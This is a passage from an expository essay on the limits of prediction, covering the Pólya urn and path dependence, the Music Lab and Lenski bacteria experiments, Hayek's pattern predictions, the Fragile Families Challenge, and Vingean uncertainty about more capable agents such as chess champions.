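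Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the choice of a coarse description is partly objective and partly subjective. The system determines which descriptions are exact, and people choose among them according to what they want to know. Sometimes an exact description includes what they want to know. Rule 184, for example, is a simple model of one-lane traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves one cell to the right whenever the space ahead is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of two and recorded only whether each block held no cars, one or two. These blocks follow an exact rule of their own, which predicts where the traffic jams will be and might be all a road planner needs. But the blocks do not record which of the two cells a single car is in, so a pedestrian could not use the coarse rule to find out whether the space in front of him will be empty at a particular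 moment.

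## Path dependence and repeated histories

A forecaster can safely ignore small details only if they do not affect the large-scale result. The accidents in Laplace's urn cancelled out over a long series of draws. But if each accident makes others of the same kind more likely, they may never cancel out. *Path dependence* means that a system's final result depends on the order of early, often accidental, events. Railway track gauge is a standard example. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, explains that none of the equipment built for George Stephenson's gauge in the early nineteenth century is still in use, but the gauge is, partly because wheels and track have to fit each other.

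Small events can have large effects in both chaotic systems and path-dependent processes, and Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that people confuse the two. The exact starting state of a chaotic system fixes everything that follows, whereas early chance events in a path-dependent process only change the probabilities of later ones. The result of a path-dependent process often becomes predictable once the early steps are over, but watching which half of the interval the chaotic doubling map visits never makes its next step easier to predict.

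### The Pólya urn

An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with a new ball of the same colour. Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya studied this process in the 1920s.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. The chance of two reds is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance of two blues is the same. That leaves a 1/3 chance of one of each, so after two draws, counts of zero, one and two reds are equally likely.

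Pal and Mesikepp (2025), in *Finite Markov Chains and Monte-Carlo Methods*, prove that this holds for any number of draws. A particular sequence of *n* draws that contains *k* reds has the same probability whatever its order, because changing the order only rearranges the factors in the calculation. That probability is

$$p=\frac{(1\cdot 2\cdots k)\,\big(1\cdot 2\cdots (n-k)\big)}{2\cdot 3\cdots (n+1)}$$

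There are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) sequences with exactly *k* reds. Multiplying this number by the probability of each sequence gives *n*!/(*n* + 1)!, so the chance of exactly *k* reds is 1/(*n* + 1) for every *k*.

After 100 draws, every count of red draws from 0 to 100 therefore has a probability of 1/101. The chance of drawing between 40 and 60 reds is about 21%, compared with 96% for getting that many heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin.

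Even so, the share of red balls in any one run is certain to settle down. Later draws have less influence, since the first draw moves the share from one-half to either one-third or two-thirds, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Many small moves could still add up, but they have no tendency in either direction. If the urn holds *N* balls and a share *x* of them are red, the expected share after the next draw is

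$$x\cdot\frac{xN+1}{N+1}+(1-x)\cdot\frac{xN}{N+1}=x$$

*Basic models and questions in statistical network analysis* (2016) uses the argument that a quantity must converge if it stays between 0 and 1 and has no expected drift.

Before the first draw, every final share of red is equally likely. After *r* reds and *b* blues, the urn is the same as a new urn with *r* + 1 red balls and *b* + 1 blue ones. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* gives the distribution of the final share for any starting contents. For this urn, the density of the final red share *x* is proportional to *x*^*r*(1 − *x*)^*b*. The table applies this formula to a run in which about 70% of the draws are red.

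| Draws seen | Reds among them | 95% range for the final share of red | Chance that red ends with a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5% to 97.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 16% to 99% | 75% |
| 10 | 7 | 39% to 89% | 89% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 67% to 73% | over 99.9% |

If the first draw is red, red has a three-in-four chance of a final majority. After a hundred draws, the final majority color is almost certain. The next draw remains uncertain, though. If red's share settles at 70%, someone who always bets on red will still lose 30% of the time.

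The urn also differs from the chaotic doubling map, whose long-run averages are the same for almost every starting number. The urn's long-run average depends on chance draws, so nobody knows the general direction in advance. Path dependence carries the unpredictability of the early draws into the final share but doesn't create it. An observer who could predict each draw from the movements of the hand could also predict the final share. Whether the limit is structural therefore depends on why the early events are uncertain.

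### Order and lock-in

Page argues that the Pólya urn is not strictly path-dependent, because the number of reds and blues matters but their order does not. He calls this weaker property "phat dependence", using an anagram of "path".

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models how the order in which customers arrive can decide which technology wins. In a simple version, half of all customers prefer product A and half prefer product B, but everyone buys whichever product is at least three sales ahead, because popular products are more useful. Suppose three customers of each kind arrive. If those who prefer A come first, A takes a lead of three and the others buy it too, so A wins by six sales to none. B wins by the same margin if those who prefer B come first. If the two kinds alternate, each product sells three and neither has locked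 in the market.

When the two kinds of customer arrive at random, one product gains a lead of three after nine customers on average, and everyone buys it from then on. Arthur proved that his own model also locks in eventually, according to *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*. He concluded that the winner need not be the more efficient technology, that knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict the winner, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily dislodge it.

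History matters in the long run if separate runs of the same process end differently. They may not, even when each step depends on earlier ones. In one of Page's examples, each drawn ball goes back with a new ball of the *opposite* colour, so every draw depends on the earlier draws, but each colour's share always settles at one-half. Reinforcement does not guarantee different outcomes either. If both colours reinforce themselves but one does so much more strongly, that colour takes over in every run.

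### The Music Lab experiment

Nobody can rerun the music market to see whether a hit song would be a hit again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a small market that they could run several times. On their website, 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free.

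The website assigned each person at random to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". The independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. People in a world also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All songs started with zero downloads. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the website listed each world's most downloaded songs first.

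Social influence made success more unequal. In both experiments, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and it was wider in the second experiment than in the first.

To measure unpredictability, Salganik and colleagues took the difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds and averaged it over all 28 pairs of worlds. The worlds would have differed somewhat even without social influence, because each had only about 20 downloads per song. They therefore split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves. The worlds differed more than the halves, and most in the second experiment.

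Quality still limited how well or badly a song could do. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by a song's share of downloads in the independent group. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Success was hardest to predict for the best songs when measured by share of downloads, and for songs in the middle when measured by rank.

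The second experiment isolates social influence less well than the first, because songs at the top of a list may get more clicks even from people who ignore the download counts. The participants also differed (36% were female in the first experiment and 74% in the second), although Salganik and colleagues doubted that this had much effect. Neither problem affects the comparison between worlds within each experiment.

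Salganik and colleagues call the unpredictability inherent because knowing more about the songs or the participants would not remove it. The experiment supports this for knowledge available before the market opens, since the same songs and statistically indistinguishable groups of people led to different hits. Someone who watches the early downloads might still forecast well, just as early draws from the urn help predict its later composition. The average difference between worlds stayed fairly stable as more people arrived, which suggests that later visitors did not erase the differences that earlier ones had created.

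### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain to find out whether evolution repeats itself. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each population to a fresh glucose solution, where it grows a hundredfold in nearly seven generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later. The experiment had reached 82,000 generations by 2025, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025).

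The researchers measure fitness by mixing evolved bacteria with revived ancestors and comparing how fast they multiply. Fitness rose in all twelve populations, quickly at first and then more slowly. In 2013 Lenski's group reported that a power law described the first 50,000 generations well, as Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action* recounts. The curve has the form

$$w(t)=(1+bt)^a$$

where *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor, *t* is the number of generations, and *a* and *b* are constants, with *a* between 0 and 1. Such a curve keeps flattening but never reaches a ceiling.

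Other changes were also similar across the flasks. For example, the cells became larger and started growing sooner after each transfer. Mutations often affected the same genes in different flasks. But *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* notes that the exact mutations and their order are usually unpredictable in experiments of this kind.

Bacteria in only one flask evolved the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen is present. The solution contains citrate, which helps the bacteria obtain iron, but *E. coli* normally cannot eat it in these conditions because it cannot bring it into the cell. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, some bacteria in one flask began to feed on the citrate, and the flask became visibly cloudier as they multiplied. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) reports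 that no other flask has followed in the two decades since.

### Restarting evolution from frozen samples

A single, extremely rare mutation might explain why only one flask changed. Or citrate use might require an ordinary mutation that works only after certain others have occurred. Zachary Blount, one of Lenski's graduate students, used the frozen samples to test these explanations. Bacteria revived from any generation should be equally likely to evolve citrate use if one rare mutation was enough, but those from later generations should evolve it more often if other mutations had to come first.

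In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) found that bacteria from later generations evolved the ability to use citrate more often than those from earlier ones. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Some appeared, though rarely, among bacteria from later samples. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least one enabling mutation had arisen by generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before anyone saw the trait.

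*E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally silent when oxygen is present. In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) found that the final step was the duplication of a stretch of DNA, which put this gene under the control of a switch that works in oxygen. At least three lineages had coexisted in the flask for more than 10,000 generations before the duplication. All three included bacteria that could evolve citrate use, though some lineages did so more readily than others. This implies that several enabling mutations had arisen over the population's history.

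Researchers still do not fully know what made this flask different. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, argue that a population had to keep its potential to evolve citrate use until competition subsided. Earlier history can also limit how a population diversifies, as Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025) report for *E. coli* in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*.

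Scott Minnich of the University of Idaho disputes that history played a role. In 2016 he and his colleagues changed the growing conditions and obtained citrate-using bacteria much sooner. He told The Scientist that "there's no historical contingency required" (*Week in Review*). His result is good evidence that *E. coli* can evolve the trait quickly when conditions favour it, but it does not explain why later bacteria from Lenski's flask evolved it more readily than their ancestors in Blount's tests. The enabling mutations therefore seem to have mattered under Lenski's conditions, though not under all conditions.

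### Gould and Conway Morris

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past and letting it run again. He expected every replay to produce a radically different living world because he thought the results of evolution were highly sensitive to the details of history (Blount, 2017, *Replaying evolution*). Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, replied that evolution can take many routes but that its "destinations are limited" (quoted in National Geographic, *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*).

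Conway Morris's main evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar features. In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable*, he notes that bacteria and archaea, two ancient branches of single-celled life, independently evolved rotating tails for swimming and adapted separately to extreme heat and salt. Among animals, *Anolis* lizards diversified in similar ways on different Caribbean islands.

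These cases show that some results recur, but we can't judge from them how much of evolution is repeatable, because they exclude features that evolved only once and features that could have evolved but never did. Related lineages may also converge because they started out alike. The lizards, for instance, inherited similar bodies and genes from a common ancestor. This objection applies less to the swimming tails, because the two branches separated so long ago.

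Gould's argument has a gap too, because "contingent" can describe either an unlikely event that could easily have gone otherwise or an event that depends on an earlier one. Dependence makes evolution unpredictable only if the earlier events vary between replays. If a mutation helps only after another mutation has occurred, but the other one occurs in every population, both may appear every time. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports an experiment in which many mutations depended on earlier ones and the populations still evolved very similarly.

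In Lenski's flasks, the changes in fitness and cell size support Conway Morris's view that evolution tends to repeat itself, while the evolution of citrate use supports Gould's view that it depends on accidents of history. Citrate use mattered because the bacteria that evolved it came to dominate their flask and then diversified. But the flasks hold a single species in a constant environment, and a few decades of evolution there are not enough to establish what would happen to a whole biosphere over hundreds of millions of years.

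### What parallel runs can show

The Pólya urn shows how little we can learn about alternative histories from observing just one. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1 at random, makes a coin that lands heads with that probability, and tosses it repeatedly. Pal and Mesikepp prove that the record of heads and tails has exactly the same probabilities as the record of reds and blues from the urn. From a single record with 70% reds or heads, no statistical test can tell us whether accidents built up that share or the coin had a fixed bias from the start.

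A second run can distinguish between the two explanations. The same coin will again give about 70% heads in a long series, but a restarted urn can settle at any proportion, and two runs of the urn will differ by 33 percentage points on average. The Music Lab needed several worlds because in any single one, the hits might have seemed to deserve their success. AI researchers use the same method when they train a neural network several times from different random starts.

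Blount et al. (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, call an experiment like Lenski's a parallel replay, in which initially identical populations evolve side by side. Such an experiment can estimate how often a result occurs, but only roughly if there are few runs. One success in twelve flasks is compatible with a true frequency from about 0.2% to 38%. The estimate also applies only to the conditions the runs share. If all twelve flasks have the same food and temperature, comparing them cannot show what a change in climate or an asteroid would do.

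Restarting from saved samples can show when an outcome became more likely. Blount's replays did this for citrate use, much as the urn table does for a red majority. Researchers can do this only where someone has kept samples, and nobody can restart a person's life or the whole of life on Earth. Islands and lakes provide partial repeats, but each has its own climate and founding species. For an event that happened once, researchers can still study the mechanism, as they did with the citrate gene. They can then learn which steps the result depended on, but not how often those steps would occur again.

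## Hayek's pattern prediction and the limits of social data

An economist cannot freeze an economy and restart it from an earlier date, as Lenski's group does with bacteria. Friedrich Hayek, who shared the 1974 Nobel prize in economics, thought the more basic difficulty was that economists could never collect all the facts on which market prices depend. In his view, they could understand how a market works and still be unable to predict its prices. They could make only *pattern predictions*, which state what kind of order will arise but not its details.

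Hayek set out the argument in *Degrees of Explanation* (1955), *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964) and his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974, reprinted 1989). He began by objecting that discussions of scientific method relied almost entirely on the example of classical physics, whose methods might not suit every science. Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. Some patterns appear only when many elements interact, so a model needs many variables to reproduce them.
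2. The result depends on how particular elements are connected, so statistics about the elements cannot replace information about each one.
3. To predict a specific outcome, a forecaster therefore needs the value of every variable that affects it.
4. Nobody can ascertain all of these values.
5. So a theory can predict the kind of order that will arise and rule out other kinds, but it cannot fill in the details.

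Hayek's example for the first step is competition, which produces certain results only among a fairly large number of people. For the second, he borrowed the mathematician Warren Weaver's distinction between unorganised and organised complexity. Laplace's urn is unorganised because only the share of white balls matters, not how the balls are arranged. An economy is organised because the connections between its parts matter too. Two countries may have the same number of steelworks and carmakers, but closing one steelworks will do far more damage in the country where every carmaker buys from it.

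Hayek illustrated the third and fourth steps with a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew each player's attention, perceptions, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result. No spectator can find these things out, but one who knows the rules of various games will soon recognise which game they are playing and know what kinds of action to expect.

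In a market, the relevant facts are spread among all the buyers and sellers, each of whom knows things that nobody else does. Hayek noted that Spanish scholars had concluded centuries earlier that a price depends on so many circumstances that only God could know it. A computer could not supply the missing facts, although Hayek said in 1974 that it could easily do the rest once someone had them all. Of the three remedies for ignorance, then, only better data would help, and he thought these data were sometimes impossible to get.

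Hayek concluded that people should provide good conditions for society to grow, as a gardener does for plants, rather than try to shape it as a craftsman shapes an object.

### Natural selection and general equilibrium

Hayek thought Darwin's theory of natural selection was probably the best example of a valuable theory that describes only "a general pattern whose detail we can never fill in". The theory implies that inherited traits tend to spread if they help organisms reproduce. Lenski's bacteria did become fitter in all twelve flasks, but nobody could have used the theory to predict that the bacteria in one flask would start feeding on citrate.

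His other example was general equilibrium theory, which Léon Walras developed in the nineteenth century. It uses a system of equations to describe the prices and quantities of all goods when demand equals supply in every market. A single market is enough to show what such equations can predict without data. Suppose that the quantities demanded and supplied at a price *p* are

$$q_{\text{demand}}=a-bp,\qquad q_{\text{supply}}=c+dp$$

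where *b* and *d* are positive. The two are equal when

$$p=\frac{a-c}{b+d},\qquad q=\frac{ad+bc}{b+d}$$

Someone who knows that *a* = 100, *b* = 2, *c* = 10 and *d* = 1 can calculate a price of 30 and a quantity of 40. Someone who knows only that *b* and *d* are positive cannot calculate either, but can still predict that both will rise if demand increases (a larger *a*) and nothing else changes. Hayek called a theory of this kind "algebraic", because its users cannot replace the letters with numbers. He thought that in many fields such theories might be all the theoretical knowledge anyone would ever have.

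### Missing data and missing theory

The market example assumes that the equations are complete. Scheall (2015), in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, argues that Hayek's views imply a second kind of ignorance that Hayek never spelled out. Forecasters have a *data problem* if their model is complete but they cannot find the values to put into it. They have a *theory problem* if the model leaves out something relevant, so that they could not work out the result even with all the data.

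In the market above, not knowing *a* is a data problem. If buyers also react to the price they expect next month, there is a theory problem too, because the demand equation has no term for expectations. Someone who knew *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* exactly could still get the price wrong. Both apprentices who forecast the fish pond had a data problem, and only the Freshman also had a theory problem.

Scheall places predictions on a scale from 0, for a statement that rules out nothing, to 1, for a prediction that rules out every event but one. A complete model without any data falls in between, and each value a forecaster fills in moves it closer to 1. Removing variables from the model moves it towards 0.

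Some predictions are hard to rank on this scale. A complete model without data gives an outline of the whole pattern, while a smaller model with all its data gives every detail of one part. Scheall argues that no general rule can settle which prediction excludes more possibilities. Counting the known facts is also not enough, because some facts matter more than others. A forecaster also needs to know how much circumstances can change before the pattern breaks down.

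In his Nobel lecture, Hayek said that the main difficulty was not formulating theories. But in a 1956 essay he wrote that hardly any social event can be understood adequately without several disciplines. Scheall takes this as an implicit admission of the theory problem. A better theory could solve that problem wherever the missing causes are discoverable. A failed social forecast is weak evidence for Hayek's fourth step, because the forecaster may have had the wrong model.

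### Do pattern predictions exclude enough?

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations, and that the more it rules out, the better. For example, the claim that a planet moves in a circle rules out more than the claim that it moves in an ellipse, because a circle is only one kind of ellipse. By this standard, pattern predictions look weak, and a critic may suspect that they rule out almost nothing.

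Hayek replied that predictions differ only in how much they rule out. In a passage from the 1955 essay, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), he compares predicting the exact second of tomorrow's full moon with predicting that the moon will not be full tomorrow. The second rules out much less, but such predictions can be very useful. A traveller, for example, may care more about the lack of water on a route than about most of what he will find there.

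Hayek's 1964 essay, written for a volume in Popper's honour, gives examples of what the theory of natural selection rules out. If horses suddenly began to give birth to foals with wings, biologists would consider the theory refuted. Hayek accepted that theories of complex phenomena are harder to falsify than theories of simple ones, and he thought this was unavoidable if such phenomena were to be studied at all.

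Some pattern predictions are exact. According to an introduction to a reprint of *The theory of complex phenomena*, researchers can use chaos theory to predict the boundary between orderly and disorderly behaviour, and can test that prediction at particular points. In Lorenz's 1963 equations, for example, steady circulation becomes unstable when ρ, which measures how strongly the fluid is heated, rises above about 24.7. Anyone can check this threshold on a computer without predicting any trajectory far ahead.

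Patterns in an economy are harder to test. Hayek blamed unemployment on a mismatch between what people want to buy and how the economy allocates labour and other resources, and he said that nobody could measure the mismatch. He admitted that there was strong quantitative evidence for the rival theory, that employment depends on total spending, but he still rejected that theory. He said his own theory would be false if wages rose generally while the money supply stayed constant and unemployment did not follow. But so much else changes in a real economy that a defender could blame such a result on some unmeasured factor. Scheall notes that scientists in any field can rescue a theory this way. It is especially easy, though, when the theory's supporters say that many of the relevant facts cannot be measured.

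In another passage from 1955, which DBx (2019) quotes in *Bonus Quotation of the Day*, Hayek wrote that conclusions drawn from several well-established hypotheses are valuable even when nobody can test the conclusions themselves. Relying on this indirect support is reasonable only if the hypotheses leave out nothing important, so the theory problem weakens this defence too.

General equilibrium theory also rules out fewer outcomes than the example of a single market suggests. In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that even if every buyer chooses rationally, total demand can respond to prices in almost any way. The prediction that higher demand raises the price depends on further assumptions, such as the positive *b* and *d* above. Hayek was right that a theory without numbers can be falsifiable, but its assumptions determine whether it is.

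### The Fragile Families Challenge

Hayek's fourth step may have been true only in his own time. Companies and governments now hold detailed records on millions of people, and machine-learning programs can search thousands of variables for patterns. Matthew Salganik, who had earlier run the Music Lab experiment, helped to organise the Fragile Families Challenge, a large test of what these methods can do. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The test concerned the lives of individual families, so it bears only indirectly on Hayek's claims about prices.

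The data came from a study of children born around 2000 in large American cities, most of them to unmarried parents. Researchers collected data at birth and at about ages one, three, five and nine. They interviewed parents, children and teachers, tested the children's vocabulary and observed their homes. The Challenge data covered 4,242 families and 12,942 variables, but about 73% of the entries were blank, partly because interviewers skipped questions that did not apply.

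From these data, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15:

- the child's grade point average, or GPA, which runs from 1 to 4
- the child's grit, or perseverance
- the household's material hardship
- whether the household had been evicted
- whether the child's caregiver had been laid off
- whether the caregiver had taken part in job training

The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half of the families and kept those for three-eighths secret until the final scoring. The rest went towards a public leaderboard. Holding back data prevents a team from scoring well just by fitting accidents in the families it has already seen. The score was

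$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

where the sums run over the secret families, *y* is the actual outcome, *ŷ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average outcome in the data the teams had. A perfect set of predictions scores 1. Predicting the average for everyone scores 0.

The best scores were 0.19 for GPA, about 0.2 for material hardship, and around 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With a score of 0.19, the typical error is still 90% as large as the error from predicting the average GPA for every child, because the square root of 1 − 0.19 is 0.9.

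The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education, her marital status at the birth, and the outcome or a close proxy, measured when the child was nine. The size of the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique. This suggests that the teams' methods were not the main obstacle, but the teams all used the same data and so shared its gaps.

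A forecast can be useful even if its score is low. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025), which re-examines the Challenge, the scores for the yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare because some outcomes were much rarer than others. Only 6% of the families had been evicted, while 23% of the caregivers had taken part in job training. Suppose a model correctly gives a tenth of families a 24% risk of eviction and the rest a 4% risk, for an average of 6%. Its expected *R*² is only about 0.06, but a charity that can help one family in ten would benefit greatly from knowing which families have six times the risk of the others.

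### What the models missed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study to find out why the predicted grades were so often wrong (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They chose many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted, and some whose grades it had predicted well. The lead interviewer for each family did not know the child's actual or predicted GPA.

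Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error into two parts:

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big]=E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]+E\big[(\hat f(X)-E[Y\mid X])^2\big]$$

Here *X* is everything the data contain about a child, *Y* is the child's GPA and *f̂* is the model. The first part, *irreducible error*, comes from differences between children with identical data. The second, *learning error*, is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average GPA for those children. Suppose two children have identical data, and one gets a GPA of 2 and the other a 4. The best forecast for both is 3, which has a squared error of 1. A model that predicts 2.5 has an average squared error of 1.25, of which 0.25 is learning error.

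The interviews pointed to three sources of irreducible error. One is events that happen after the last survey. Bella's father died after she was nine, her mother became depressed, and Bella struggled at school and eventually dropped out. Charles, who attended school online, had a predicted GPA of 3.15 but reported 1.75 for a term in which he worked in the basement and often played video games there. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from working downstairs.

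Another source of error is facts the surveys could have recorded but did not. Lola's GPA was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. When she was young, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents provided an address that let her enrol in a better school. The third source is imprecise measurement. Hennessey answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available. They fought physically, and her mother sometimes called the police. Hennessey's GPA was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

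These explanations are plausible, but the families gave them after the event. Other children may have lost a parent and kept their grades up. The interviews also do not show how much each source contributed to the total error. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that they thought would have improved the predictions much.

Learning error was also likely to be high. If every variable had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Almost every child would be unique, so nobody could observe the average grade of children with the same data. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, the teams would have to estimate 500,500 quantities from 2,121 children with known grades.

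Collecting more data therefore does not always help. Adding children to the sample reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged. Adding variables can reduce irreducible error, but it may increase learning error by more. Hayek imagined economists who had the right equations and lacked only the values to put in them. The Challenge teams had neither the equations nor the values, so their poor results could reflect a lack of theory as much as a lack of data.

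### What a low score can prove

Here, "irreducible" means only that no model could remove the error using the chosen variables, so the unpredictability need not be structural. A survey question about neighbours, for instance, might have picked up some of what helped Lola. To protect the families' privacy, the organisers left the original study's genetic and geographic information out of the Challenge and added random noise to some of the other variables. The scores therefore do not show how well outcomes could be predicted even from the data that researchers had already gathered.

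Newer models can use other kinds of data. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used language models to make predictions from essays that people born in Britain in 1958 wrote as children. According to its full title, the predictions were close to or better than those from genomics or expert assessment. An essay can reveal things about a child that no survey question covers, so the result is some evidence that researchers can obtain part of the missing information. But the study predicted different outcomes from the Challenge, so its results can't be compared directly with the 0.19 for GPA. The researchers also acknowledge that their findings may not apply to today's pupils.

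Events after the last survey are a better candidate for a structural limit, because no survey of nine-year-olds can record what happens to them at twelve. But some later events have causes that could be measured earlier. For example, a medical examination might show that a parent is at high risk of dying. It is harder to think of a measurement at age nine that would have predicted where Charles would do his schoolwork in one particular term. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions over very short periods, such as a day, which leave less time for such events.

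Researchers can look for the limit by changing one part of the task at a time, as Selz and Craig did with the starting error in weather models. If the score stops improving as the number of families grows, the remaining error is probably irreducible for those variables. Adding new variables, with enough families to learn from, would then show whether predictions can improve further. *As good as it gets?* (2024) proposes another way to estimate the best possible performance on a prediction task. Any such limit applies only to the variables tried, whereas Hayek's fourth step covers every fact that anyone could collect.

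## Agents whose goals are known but whose actions are not

Hayek's economist cannot predict a price because other people hold facts that he lacks. A weak player watching a chess game has all the relevant facts, since she can see every piece and knows that both players want to win. Even so, she cannot reliably predict a world champion's next move. If she could predict his move in every position, she could play as well as he does by making those moves herself. She can still be almost certain that he will beat an ordinary club player.

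In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, asks what it means to believe that one chess player is better than another. When he tries to guess the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, he can only choose the best move he can find himself. He would guess the same move for a weaker grandmaster, so his belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only his forecast of who will win.

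*Vingean uncertainty*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, means being less sure of a capable agent's next action while being more sure of the result it will reach. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, puts numbers on the two halves of this definition:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the observer gives to possibility *i*, and the answer is in bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit. If five moves look equally likely, the next move carries log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Forty such moves by the champion carry 93 bits, so they could form any of about 10^28 equally likely sequences. If the observer is 99% sure that the champion will win, the result of the game carries only 0.08 bits.

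### A random player with the same moves

A champion's victory is predictable even when the individual moves are not. Many plausible-looking sequences of moves would lose, so the prediction depends on the champion's skill in choosing moves. The share of heads in a long series of coin tosses is also predictable when the individual tosses are not, but nobody has to choose the tosses, because nearly all long sequences contain about 50% heads.

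Suppose that at three points in a game, a player has five moves that look equally good to the spectator, but one of the five loses. A player who avoids the losing move all three times wins. The spectator cannot tell which move loses, so she gives each of the five a 20% chance of being played, both by the champion and by someone who picks among the five at random. The random player has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of winning. The table also includes a player who picks at random from all the legal moves, assuming thirty legal moves and a 1% chance of winning.

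| Player | Uncertainty about the next move | Chance of winning | Uncertainty about the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion | 2.3 bits | 99% | 0.08 bits |
| Random choice among five plausible moves | 2.3 bits | 51% | 1.0 bit |
| Random choice among thirty legal moves | 4.9 bits | 1% | 0.08 bits |

The spectator's forecasts of the next move are the same for the first two players, but her forecasts of the result are very different. This is possible only because she cannot calculate what each move leads to. If she could, she would know which moves lose and would assign zero probability to the champion choosing them. She could then work out each player's chance of winning from her forecasts of his moves.

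How an observer should interpret a surprising move also depends on who makes it. If the champion makes a move that the observer thought was bad, the observer should suspect that it is better than it looks, whereas the same move from the random player is probably a mistake.

A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a pinball's path is also hard to predict, although everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another reader replied that someone who knows the probability of every bounce can work out where the ball will end up without considering goals. Similar probabilities for Kasparov's moves would not be enough to predict that he wins. One would also have to know that he chooses his moves to win. The player in the last row of the table is like the pinball, because his defeat follows from most legal moves being bad.

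### From Vinge to Vinge's principle

Vinge ran into this problem as a writer, because an author can say that a character is brilliant but has to come up with the brilliant ideas himself. He had planned a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, but when he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him nobody could write such a story.

Vinge (1993) predicted in *Technological Singularity* that technology would soon create intelligences greater than human. He wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to imagine what came next felt "an opaque wall across the future". In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise the idea, and 13 did (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). In the email debate that followed, collected as Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge made the milder claim that superhuman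 intelligence would produce progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

Hal Finney, a programmer, questioned the common comparison between humans facing a superintelligence and insects facing humans. He pointed out that insects deal with humans fairly well despite knowing nothing of human society. Butterflies avoid large animals, and fleas and cockroaches thrive in people's homes. Their behaviour fits the few facts about humans that matter to them. Humans might likewise predict some simple aspects of a superintelligence's behaviour without understanding its thoughts. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because insects cannot foresee some human actions, such as the use of insecticide.

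Yudkowsky took part in the 1998 debate and later turned Vinge's problem into a claim about agents in general. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), he described "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". *Vinge's Principle*, a page on Arbital, a mathematics and AI reference site he helped to found, states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play.

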